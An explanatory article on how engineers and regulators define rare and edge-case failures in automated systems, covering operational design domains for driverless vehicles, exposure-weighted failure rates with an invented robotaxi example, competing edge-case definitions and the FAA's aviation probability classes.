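# What counts as a rare or edge-case failure in an automated system: frequency and the operational design domain

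## Operating conditions and the three meanings of "rare"

Automated systems do work that people would otherwise do, such as driving taxis, landing aircraft and answering customers' questions. All of them sometimes fail. A system's engineers, operator or regulator may call a failure rare or an edge case. "Edge case" is a disputed term, but it usually refers to an unusual situation that needs specific design attention.

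Calling a failure "rare" or an "edge case" can mean three different things. The first is that the situation in which the system failed seldom arises. The second is that the system seldom fails in that situation, however often the situation comes up. The third is that the situation lies at or beyond the conditions the engineers built the system for. A failure can be rare in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. Supporting the first claim requires records of what the system meets in use, the second requires a count of failures in one kind of situation, and the third requires a design document.

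Manufacturers of driverless vehicles write down the conditions they designed each vehicle for and call this description an operational design domain, or ODD.

### The operational design domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE is an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. It first issued the document in 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

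J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives, with varying amounts of help. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software together, performs the whole driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road and responding to other traffic. A Level 3 system needs a person who is ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not, but like a Level 3 system it works only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system has no such restriction.

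J3016 defines the ODD as the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions may concern weather, geography or time of day, or require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. SAE's examples are mostly narrow. One feature works only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. One vehicle works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A truck carries parts by day along one prescribed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

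The word "designed" matters in this definition because an ODD records a decision by the people who built the product. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, holds that the manufacturer defines the ODD as part of the product's overall design, and that outsiders can specify it only through particular limits, such as a local ordinance against driverless operation in certain zones at certain times. The manufacturer's reasons may be technical, but AVSC also lists the use case and the business model among them. A condition outside the ODD is therefore one that the manufacturer left out, and it need not be difficult, unusual or dangerous.

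People in the industry do not always distinguish the conditions a system is designed for from the conditions that actually exist. ASAM, an association that writes data standards for vehicle development and testing, complains about this in its concept for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for describing ODDs. ASAM reserves "ODD" for the conditions the system should be able to handle and uses "operational domain" for real-world conditions. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of operational domain. The target operational domain is the conditions where an operator will deploy the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle right now.

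ISO is not quite consistent about whether the ODD or the target domain is larger. In one clause it states that the target domain will often contain the ODD, and a few lines later that one can generally expect the ODD to contain the target domain. The first statement is best read as describing the usual case and the second as an aim. For example, a city that wants driverless buses should buy buses whose ODD covers the city. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover every occurrence in the target domain. Where the target domain is larger, it expects the manufacturer to add measures against the extra risk.

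### How engineers write an ODD

Much of the method began in Britain, where Khastgir (2020) drew up a list of attributes for the British Standards Institution (BSI) in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI published the list as PAS 1883, and ISO 34503 drew on it. BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the ISO standard (*PAS 1883:2025*, 2025).

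ISO 34503 puts every condition under one of three headings. Scenery elements stay in one place: zones, roads and their surfaces, junctions, tunnels, and signs. A bridge that opens for ships still counts as scenery because its location does not change. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are those that move, including all other traffic and the automated vehicle itself.

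The attributes under each heading divide into finer ones, and ISO lets the writer choose how much detail to specify. An engineer who writes only "rainfall" includes rain of every intensity, even cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the ODD has to state that limit. Similarly, once the writer names a zone, everything inside it belongs to the ODD unless the writer explicitly excludes it.

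Even a rainfall figure in millimetres can be ambiguous. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, as Khastgir points out, so the intensity at the car may be well above the average that a rain gauge or radar reports. PAS 1883 therefore calls for the measurement interval and area as well as the threshold. Without them, two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a car was inside its ODD at a given time.

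Attributes also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle has a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A yes-or-no checklist of attributes cannot express that, so Khastgir also gives a version in sentences using "we allow" and "we do not allow". The sample below uses that wording and ISO's three headings for an invented driverless taxi service in one part of a city.

- Scenery: we allow the geo-fenced central district; distributor and local roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h; crossroads, T-junctions and roundabouts; asphalt and concrete, dry or wet. We do not allow motorways, slip roads, tunnels, rail crossings, or icy or flooded roads.
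- Environmental conditions: we allow day and night, wind up to 15 m/s, and rain up to 7.6 mm/h as a one-minute average. We do not allow snowfall, or fog that cuts visibility below 200 m.
- Dynamic elements: we allow cars, vans, lorries, buses, motorcycles, emergency vehicles, parked vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and animals, and a speed of up to 50 km/h for the taxi itself.
- Exception: in rain above 2.5 mm/h we do not allow the taxi to exceed 30 km/h.

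A real ODD would run to many pages, but even this short example shows that an ODD lists permitted conditions without their frequencies. It permits buses and animals in the same line, although a taxi in this district may pass a bus on every trip and meet a loose horse once in several years. Being inside the ODD also does not show that anyone gave a condition much thought. Under ISO's rule about zones, a street parade in the central district is inside this ODD because nobody excluded parades.

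The list also does not describe behaviour. ASAM distinguishes an ODD, which may contain a T-junction and passenger cars, from a scenario, in which one of those cars pulls out in front of another. The sample includes pedestrians and parked vans, so it implicitly includes a child who runs out from behind a van. Most of the difficulty of driving comes from such combinations, and a single ODD contains an enormous number of them.

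Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, reports a proposal by Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik that an ODD should include the expected distribution of its elements. The proposal particularly concerns elements that are rare but in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. The phrase "rare but in scope" separates two of the three meanings. ASAM instead keeps frequency outside the ODD and calls it exposure. Under its plans, an analyst would take an ODD, work out how often a vehicle will meet a given scenario, and weight the scenario's test results by that figure.

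### Leaving the ODD

A vehicle can reach the edge of its ODD mid-trip, for example when drizzle turns into a downpour. Hawkins argues that for a road vehicle to be safe, its makers must show that it drives safely while the defined conditions hold, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

To detect whether it is within its ODD, the ADS continuously estimates the current values of the ODD's attributes, such as rain and light, and checks them against the limits. ISO asks for the ADS to predict an approaching boundary early enough to act. If an exit is imminent, the ADS should ask a person to take over, begin a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop, or switch to a degraded mode with lower performance. ISO also asks for tests both inside and outside the ODD, for example to check that the system does not start where its ODD does not allow it.

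What happens next depends on the level of automation. According to SAE International, at Level 3 the ADS alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. At Level 4 there may be nobody in the seat, so the ADS must bring the vehicle by itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may park on the shoulder, return to the depot or stop in its lane of travel, so a vehicle reported to have reached a minimal risk condition may have stopped in traffic. SAE accepts that a vehicle may briefly drive outside its ODD during this fallback, which is hard to avoid if rain starts before the vehicle reaches a safe place to stop.

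The boundary of an ODD is less exact than its written limits suggest. SAE describes a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they later fade for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. Only the second episode leads to a fallback, because SAE does not treat every passing change as an "ODD exit" and leaves the ADS to determine when a change requires a fallback. If the car crashed on the first stretch, its maker and its critics could each cite J3016 to support opposing views on whether it was still inside its ODD.

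A vehicle can also get stuck inside its ODD. In another of SAE's examples, a driverless Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot find a way round them. A remote worker sends it a new path, which the vehicle then drives itself. SAE calls this remote assistance. An investigator therefore has to establish separately whether the vehicle failed to cope and whether it was outside its ODD.

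None of this binds a manufacturer by itself. J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements, and ISO 34503 does not cover the detailed requirements for monitoring an ODD. Binding requirements have to come from governments, which have begun to introduce some. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that China has issued a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which sets strict baselines for minimal risk manoeuvres and takes effect in July 2027. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

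ISO calls the ODD of a Level 5 system unlimited, because the system can operate everywhere, and directs its standard mainly at Levels 3 and 4, where the ODD has limits to specify. The newest edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published in September 2026, summarises Level 5 as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. A failure on a road too deep in snow for any human driver would therefore not count against the system. A company that claimed Level 5 could not excuse any other failure by saying that the conditions were outside the system's design.

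### Exposure, failure and the ODD in one sum

Three questions about a failure now have names. How often does the situation arise? That is its exposure, per trip, per mile or per some other unit. How often does the system fail once it is in the situation? That is the conditional failure probability. And does the situation lie inside the ODD? The first two answers are numbers, and together they give the overall failure rate:

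$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{s} P(s) \times P(\text{failure} \mid s)$$

Here *s* runs over all the situations a vehicle can meet, *P(s)* is the exposure to one of them, and *P(failure | s)* is the conditional failure probability in it. The formula holds if the situations do not overlap and together cover every trip. Software engineers call a list of situations with their exposures an operational profile. The formula does not include the ODD, so a crash in rain that the ODD excludes adds as much to the total as a crash in sunshine.

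An invented example shows how far apart the three answers can lie. Suppose the taxi service above has trouble in only three situations, and no trip contains more than one of them. Situation A is a turn across a busy road. It arises in 10% of trips, and the system fails in it 1 time in 10,000. Situation B is a piece of furniture that falls from a lorry just ahead. It arises in 1 of 100,000 trips, and the system fails half the time. Situation C is rain above the permitted 7.6 mm/h. It arises in 2% of trips, and the system fails in it 1 time in 5,000. The sum is

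$$0.1 \times 0.0001 + 0.00001 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 0.0002 = 0.000019$$

or 1.9 failures in 100,000 trips. In a million trips it looks like this:

| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Trips with the situation | Conditional failure probability | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: turn across a busy road | Yes | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 53% |
| B: furniture falls from a lorry | Yes | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 26% |
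| C: rain above the limit | No | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 21% |

If "rare" describes situations that seldom arise, it applies only to B, since A and C come up thousands of times as often. If it describes situations in which the system seldom fails, it applies to A, where the system succeeds 9,999 times out of 10,000. If it describes situations beyond the design, it applies to C, which in this city is just wet weather. People using the word in these three ways could all be correctly describing failures of the same taxi in the same week. But A produces more than half of the system's failures, even though the system is most reliable there, because the taxis are in that situation so often.

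The remedies differ as well. To prevent five failures, the company could halve the failure probability in A, where the system is already very good, or eliminate all failures in B, which accounts for only ten trips in a million. For C, the conditional failure probability mostly measures the fallback, because the system fails if it does not detect that the rain has passed the limit, or if it detects this but then stops somewhere dangerous. The company could improve both the detection and the stopping. It could also keep its taxis at the depot when the forecast is bad, which would lower the exposure without changing the software.

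A company that reports only failures inside its ODD would publish 15 failures for the million trips instead of 19. If it later raised the rain limit so that C fell inside the ODD, the published figure would rise to 19, although passengers would be no less safe. Narrowing the ODD on paper lowers the figure, but it makes the service safer only if the vehicles then stay out of the excluded conditions.

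### How the description and the denominator change the answer

The numbers in the table depend on where an engineer decides, before measuring anything, that one situation ends and the next begins. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 turns of type A a van hides an oncoming motorcycle, and that the system fails in 1 of 10 of those turns and never in the others. A million trips then include 100 turns with a hidden motorcycle and 10 failures, which are all of A's failures. If the engineer treats these turns as a separate situation, the overall failure rate stays the same, but the 10 crashes count as frequent failures in an uncommon manoeuvre instead of very occasional failures in an everyday one.

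Both descriptions are accurate, and an ODD can't decide between them because it permits junctions, vans and motorcycles. The finer description is more useful to whoever has to repair the software, but it can also make almost any failure look rare. With enough detail, such as the van's color, the height of the sun and the day of the week, every crash is unique. A fair test is whether the extra detail changes the conditional failure probability, as the motorcycle does and the day of the week presumably does not.

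How rare a failure appears also depends on the denominator, the unit against which someone counts failures. Situation B causes 1 failure for every 2 encounters. The same failures come to 1 in 200,000 trips or, if the average trip is 5 miles long, 1 in a million miles. A reader who sees only the last figure would not guess that the system fails half the time when furniture lands in front of it. The per-encounter figure also misleads, because it hides how seldom the encounter happens. Fleet size matters too, because a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day will meet situation B about once a day and fail in it about every second day. A failure that very few passengers will ever see is therefore routine for the people who run the fleet.

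Low exposure also makes testing less reliable. If the company runs 100,000 test trips before it opens the service, it should expect 1.9 failures on the figures above, but it has about a 15% chance of seeing none. There is about a 37% chance that situation B never occurs in the test, in which case the company learns nothing from its trips about a situation in which its taxis fail half the time.

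## Competing definitions of an edge case

Engineers use "edge case" for situations that deserve special attention in design or testing, but they disagree about which ones qualify. Some define edge cases by how often they occur on the road, and others by whether the designers anticipated them. Machine learning researchers often define them relative to the system's training data. The same event can therefore be an edge case under one definition and an ordinary failure under another.

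### Edge cases and corner cases

BSI, which published the British list of ODD attributes, also keeps a vocabulary of automated driving. Its entry *Edge case* (2022) defines the term as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". A parameter is anything that can vary between scenarios, such as wind strength, so a gust of 30 m/s on an otherwise normal trip would be an edge case. BSI contrasts this with a corner case, in which several rare but plausible values coincide, such as that gust and a pedestrian on stilts. Picturing the parameters as the sides of a box helps explain the names, since one extreme value puts a scenario at an edge and several put it in a corner.

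On this definition only frequency and plausibility matter, so a taxi that copes perfectly with the gust has still met an edge case. BSI's first version, from January 2020, instead described a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge the capabilities of the system. BSI replaced it five months later. The older idea remains in DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a specification of terms for testing automated vehicles. ARCADE's *Views on definitions of edge cases* (2021), a set of slides from a European research project, quotes its requirement that the extreme values, or even the mere presence, of one or more parameters create a condition that challenges the system. The conditional failure probability is then decisive, so the same gust could be an edge case for a light delivery robot but not for a lorry.

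"Corner case" also has competing definitions. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses it to mean a combination of normal operating parameters. His example is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination might be rare. BSI would call it a corner case only if each condition were rare by itself. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases, uses the term for situations outside the normal operating parameters, which is nearly the opposite of Koopman's usage.

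In software, edge cases are sometimes defined without measuring frequency. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026), a paper on analysing the logic of programs, counts any part of a program's behaviour as an edge case if it has at least one of five properties. One is a condition that holds only at an exact threshold, and another is a departure from the common case, such as a sensor failure. The paper introduces these cases as rare or unexpected, but none of the five properties involves counting how often users reach that part of the program. If an online shop miscalculated postage only when a basket cost exactly £50, that would be an edge case in this sense even if many baskets came to that amount. Other software testers use the term for failures that are rare among users. In an example that ARCADE borrows from a testing website, a bug occurs every time, but only on a phone model that few customers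 own.

### Situations that need design attention

*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention for the vehicle to handle it reasonably and safely. "Rare" is relative, and generally covers situations that will come up often enough in a full-sized fleet to cause trouble but that the engineers have not captured in the design or the requirements. Koopman also posted the passage on his blog, along with another excerpt from the paper, *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019).

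The three authors accept that a situation therefore stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. So the number of edge cases depends as much on the state of the design work as on what happens on the road. It can also depend on the ODD, the test plan and chance, because different companies' trials will turn up different situations. The icy road with the low sun is an edge case only if the combination is infrequent and affects the system in a new way. If the vehicle manages without special design work, the combination is only a corner case. Simulation helps engineers rehearse rare events cheaply, but it does not show them which ones to test.

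Further on, Kane and colleagues widen the term to include situations that a person would find unremarkable, such as a light haze that makes the perception software fail. They hold that an edge case is whatever unexpectedly activates a defect in the requirements, design or implementation. Light haze is not rare, so their text contains two tests, rarity and surprise, which conflict when an ordinary condition causes an unexpected failure.

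Koopman also helped to write UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. According to *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026), the standard offers extensive lists of hazards and guidance on judging whether a safety case is complete. A safety case is the structured argument that a product is safe. A manufacturer that works through such lists foresees situations it would otherwise have missed, which leaves fewer edge cases, under the 2019 definition, before any vehicle reaches the road.

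Czarnecki's method applies the label "edge case" to more than rare events. He combines elements of the road environment, such as "manhole", with what he calls edge-case guidewords, such as "exploding". His catalogue lists more than 300 hazardous conditions, illustrated by over a thousand real recordings. Some guidewords denote rarity, but others denote extreme values, inherent dangers or departures from the rules, such as illegal manoeuvres by other drivers, which are not rare.

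In their survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) add novelty as a criterion by adopting Vater and colleagues' definition of an edge case as a "novel or rare" situation that needs specific design attention. Their example of novelty is the arrival of e-scooters, which may become common within weeks of a hire company's launch even though no one designed the automated vehicle with them in mind. The definition omits Koopman's condition that the design process has missed the situation, so a situation could remain an edge case after engineers have dealt with it.

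Rahmani and colleagues are not entirely consistent about combinations in their survey. They say an edge case involves one parameter at an extreme value, whereas a corner case combines several parameters at normal values. A few paragraphs later, they count a rare mix of high speed, low visibility and sharp turns as an edge case. They review research on both kinds of case because other authors use the two terms interchangeably.

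### Definitions based on distributions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes frequency in the ODD. In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it defines the ODD much as SAE does but adds the "range and distribution" of each operating parameter. SAE's examples give only ranges, and ASAM deliberately keeps frequencies out of the ODD. Suppose a camera-based landing aid is designed for visibility between 5 and 50 km. Under EASA's definition, its ODD would also record how visibility is distributed within that range, so an engineer could check whether 6 km is unusual even though the design permits it.

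EASA then sorts data into categories. Nominal data are ordinary data inside the ODD, so they exclude edge and corner cases. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. A novelty lies inside the ODD as written, but would have fallen outside it if the writers had included a parameter they overlooked. EASA lists edge and corner cases among the adverse conditions in which a robust system should maintain its performance, so an applicant could not dismiss a failure by calling it an edge or corner case. The scheme is harder to apply because EASA has given developers no further guidance on the concept of an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), written at the German Aerospace Center, therefore proposes its own tables for defining one.

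Machine learning researchers have moved from defining edge cases by the conditions of use to defining them by the training data, the examples from which a system learns. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to definitions that consist of lists of examples. They point out that one earlier classification treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

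Their alternative starts from a real scene, $x_T$. All the scenes that automated vehicles could meet follow a target distribution, $P_T$. A sensor $S$ turns the scene into an observation, $x_O = S(x_T)$, for example a camera image, and the observation has a label $y$, for example a record of which pixels show road and which show pedestrians. The observations and labels that the developers have collected form a data set, $D_O$, with its own distribution, $P_{D_O}$. The three authors count a new observation $\tilde{x}_O$, labelled $\tilde{y}$, as a corner case on a single condition:

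$$P_{D_O}(\tilde{x}_O, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$$

Under this definition, a corner case is a scene with almost no examples in the training data, regardless of how common it is in the target distribution. A scene that makes up a tenth of all driving is a corner case if the developers never recorded it, while a one-in-a-million scene is not if they collected plenty of examples. As with Koopman's 2019 definition, a corner case can stop being one, but here the developers remove it by adding data.

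Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two types of corner case. In a co-variate corner case, the whole image looks different although the objects in it are familiar, as in fog. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar image. Cityscapes, for example, is a collection of street scenes without bad weather or aeroplanes. For a system trained on it, a foggy street would be a co-variate corner case, and an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic one.

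The "≈" in the definition is hard to apply in practice. No new camera image matches an old one pixel for pixel, so on a literal reading every new image would have probability zero and be a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues instead estimate how densely the training examples lie around the new one, for instance by measuring the distance to its nearest neighbours. The result then depends on which features the software compares and where the developers set the threshold. The definition also leaves out some dangerous situations. A child running out from behind a parked car remains a risk however many such scenes the data contain. Schmidt and colleagues leave cases like this, which depend on what happens over time, to future work.

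By 2026 Koopman had adopted a similar view. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines edge cases as things under-represented in the training data or missing from it. They may be rare objects, rare events or rare combinations of common things. They may also be common objects that were absent where the company collected its data, such as high-visibility vests if its drivers avoided roadworks. He adds that it does not matter whether people consider the situation rare, or even whether it is objectively common.

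### Four situations, six definitions

The invented taxi service shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose its city is often wet, the company has narrowed the ODD to light rain, and the taxi makes a mistake in each of four situations with no equipment defect.

- Heavy rain: it falls on several trips in a hundred. The company collected its training data in a dry summer, so the data do not include it.
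- A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat: this is an everyday sight in the city, but it too is missing from the data. The engineers did not think of it.
- A hand-held stop sign: a road worker holds it up once in perhaps 10,000 trips. The data contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but not this combination, and the engineers did not plan for it.
- A stopped school bus with its stop sign extended: the taxis meet one every school day, the data contain thousands of examples, and the engineers wrote a requirement for it.

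The table shows whether each situation is an edge case or, for Schmidt and colleagues, a corner case. For EASA, it gives the category that fits best if the aviation terms are applied to a taxi.

| Definition | Heavy rain outside the ODD | Yellow raincoat | Hand-held stop sign | Stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, 2022 | No, it is common | No, it is common | No, each element is common | No, it is common |
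| Kane and colleagues, 2019 | No, the designers foresaw it | Unclear: common but unforeseen | Yes | Unclear: common and foreseen, but the failure is a surprise |
| Rahmani and colleagues, 2024 | No, neither rare nor novel | No, neither rare nor novel | Yes, it is rare | No, neither rare nor novel |
| EASA, 2024 | Outlier | Probably a novelty | Probably a novelty | Nominal data |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model | No |
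| Koopman, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No by his definition, yes by his claim about mistakes |

The definitions disagree about each of the four situations. Heavy rain shows most clearly how the edge of an ODD can differ from an edge case. ARCADE used the same example in 2021 and said that heavy rain is not rare. It also gave the example of a snowstorm that makes driving in Finland extremely difficult for about 8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. That is less than 0.1% of the time, but vehicle operators there can expect it every winter.

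Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near roadworks. In a wet city, where yellow raincoats are common, this would not be an edge case under a definition based on frequency in the world. It would be one under a definition based on the training data, although someone would have to check the data for clothing to notice it.

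The hand-held stop sign fits neither of BSI's terms, because an edge case needs one rare value and a corner case combines several values that are each rare, while none of the values here is rare. But the combination changes what the taxi should do. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, the taxi should stop, let the person cross and then drive on, but if a road worker is holding the pole, it should wait until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". According to Schmidt and colleagues, one model may classify a familiar object in an unusual place as unknown while another handles it without difficulty, so the same scene can be a corner case for only one of them.

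The school bus example matters most for public debate because Waymo's robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses. In the invented city, stopped school buses are common, fall within the operational design domain (ODD) and appear often in the data, and the engineers foresaw them. They could count as an edge case only under the 2019 surprise test or Koopman's 2026 claim, in both cases because the taxi failed.

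### Whether every mistake is an edge case

Koopman goes further than his definition when he writes that if an automated vehicle makes a mistake and its equipment has no defect, it has "by definition encountered an edge case", namely something it was under-trained on.

Koopman argues that an edge case should be judged by whether the vehicle was prepared for it, which for a learning system means whether it was trained for it. When a video of an embarrassing robotaxi incident circulates, supporters of the technology often blame a "rare" edge case and ask for patience, while other people reply that the same thing has happened to them. Koopman thinks rarity is no excuse. A rare event that could kill someone still needs handling, and a dangerous event that hurt nobody is still a safety problem, because similar events will eventually hurt someone as the fleet grows. Each edge case should therefore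 lead to a response on the road, often with the help of a remote assistant, and then to a repair by the engineers. He does not expect them to catch every case, since he believes the supply of individually rare events is practically endless.

If every mistake is an edge case, a company can't defend its latest mistake by calling it one. But the term can't explain the mistake either. Suppose someone asks why the taxi drove past the school bus, and the company answers that the bus was an edge case for the software. If the only evidence for this is that the taxi drove past the bus, the answer is circular. The term also doesn't help engineers predict failures, because they learn that something was an edge case only after the failure. And no failure could count against the claim that every mistake is an edge case, unless someone traced the failure to the equipment.

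Koopman anticipates objections in a note, where he says that he believes the statement is true and that the objections are really about whether the training can be improved. If the statement is an empirical claim, testing it requires a measure of under-representation that does not depend on the failures. The density estimates of Schmidt and colleagues could provide one. Developers could score situations by how well the training data cover them, deploy the vehicle, and compare the failure rates. If nearly all the failures came from poorly covered situations, Koopman would have strong support. The hypothetical taxi, which fails at a bus despite thousands of examples in its training data, would be evidence against him. He could answer that this bus stood at an unusual angle in unusual light, but he would then have to show that the angle or the light changes the chance of failure.

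More training data probably would not fix every edge case. The 2019 paper traced edge cases to defects in requirements, design and implementation, and more data would not correct a wrong requirement. Koopman himself describes a remote assistant who misjudges the colour of a traffic light and sends a vehicle through a red one, a mistake that the vehicle's computer could hardly be expected to detect. He also concedes that retraining sometimes fails to cure a fault, which suggests that a shortage of examples was probably not the only cause. He cites a press report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one trained model covers the whole path from sensors to driving, makes unwanted behaviour hard to remove.

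Thin coverage also doesn't always lead to failure. Koopman describes a system trained on dry and wet roads that encounters a damp one. It may treat the road as dry, which could be dangerous, or as wet, which would usually just make it cautious. His definition is therefore more useful without the claim. Engineers can use it to find gaps in the data before anything has gone wrong, without assuming that a particular failure came from such a gap.

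### Standards without a common definition

Standards bodies have not agreed on a definition of an edge case. In May 2021 the ARCADE project held an online workshop on edge cases with 70 to 80 participants. *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases* (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that DIN SAE SPEC 91381 and a United Nations working group on validating automated driving used different definitions, and it recommends further work on common terms. The different definitions reflected two ways of identifying edge cases. Some speakers deduced possible edge cases from a systematic analysis of the vehicle and its surroundings. Others, including Koopman and Tesla according to the report, regarded new edge cases as unforeseeable by definition and held that companies could find them only by monitoring vehicles on the road.

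The participants also saw why a universal list of edge cases would be difficult to make, since an edge case for one system may not be one for another. For example, conditions that cause errors in lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not affect radar. Rahmani and colleagues likewise doubt that a single threshold for "rare" could suit everyone, because the threshold would depend on the system's capabilities, its ODD, the regulations and the company's own safety goals.

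Usage still differed in October 2026. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) defines edge cases as statistical outliers that systems rarely encounter and that lie on the boundaries of the ODD. This definition requires both rarity and a position at the boundary, which are separate in the heavy-rain example. The paper later describes edge cases as real-world situations that the engineers have not tested. The two definitions can cover different situations, because engineers can test a rare situation at the boundary and leave a common one in the middle of the ODD untested.

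Hodge and colleagues take that second description from their reading of ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design has limits. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe, and Hodge and colleagues place edge cases among the unknown and unsafe ones. The boundary of the ODD is also hard to define. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) know of no method for defining an ODD completely, and conclude that the line between a shortcoming of the system and an exit from its ODD may be vague.

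Hodge and colleagues also read ISO 21448 and PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, as together requiring manufacturers to specify edge-case scenarios for testing. Rahmani and colleagues note that ISO 21448 contains no explicit quantitative definition of an edge case. If both readings are right, a manufacturer must test for edge cases but can decide for itself how rare a situation has to be to count as one.

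## Numerical probability classes in aircraft and car safety

Standards bodies have not defined "edge case" numerically, but aviation regulators assigned numbers to terms for rarity decades ago. A manufacturer that calls a failure of an airliner's systems "extremely improbable" claims that it will happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. These numbers describe how often the failure itself happens, while car makers' probability classes mostly describe how common a driving situation is.

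### The aviation classes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the aviation terms in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular describes one accepted way to comply with the rule on aircraft systems, and manufacturers may propose others. The terms apply to a "failure condition", which is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or on people, given the phase of flight and the weather.

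| Term | Meaning in words | Average probability per flight hour | Most severe effect allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort |
| Remote | Not in the life of each aircraft, but several times among a number of them | About 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries |
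| Extremely remote | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | Hazardous: much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| Extremely improbable | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in a billion or less | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour would occur about 600 times in the fleet. At 1 in 10 million per hour, it would occur about 6 times. At 1 in a billion per hour, there is about a 6% chance that it would occur at all.

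The manufacturer's engineers first decide how severe a failure would be, and that determines how rare it has to be. If they class a catastrophic failure condition as major, they can accept a probability 10,000 times too high.

When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA also requires engineers to meet the limit for that phase, without averaging the risk over the hours of cruising. Engineers should also usually assume a probability of 1 for any condition that the aircraft's design specifically covers, such as flying on instruments in cloud or landing in very poor visibility. A manufacturer therefore can't use the rarity of fog to justify an unreliable fog-landing system. In the terms of the taxi example, the FAA sets the exposure to 1, so the manufacturer has to control the conditional failure probability.

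### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. According to the FAA's history, British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.

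Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard together, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions caused by its systems, and divided the allowance equally:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The FAA adopted much the same values in 1982 and has kept them. Two of the three inputs were rough guesses, and the number 100 was chosen mainly for convenience. If the invented fleet had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, it would have, on average, about six catastrophic accidents in its lifetime, even though each condition would be "extremely improbable" by itself.

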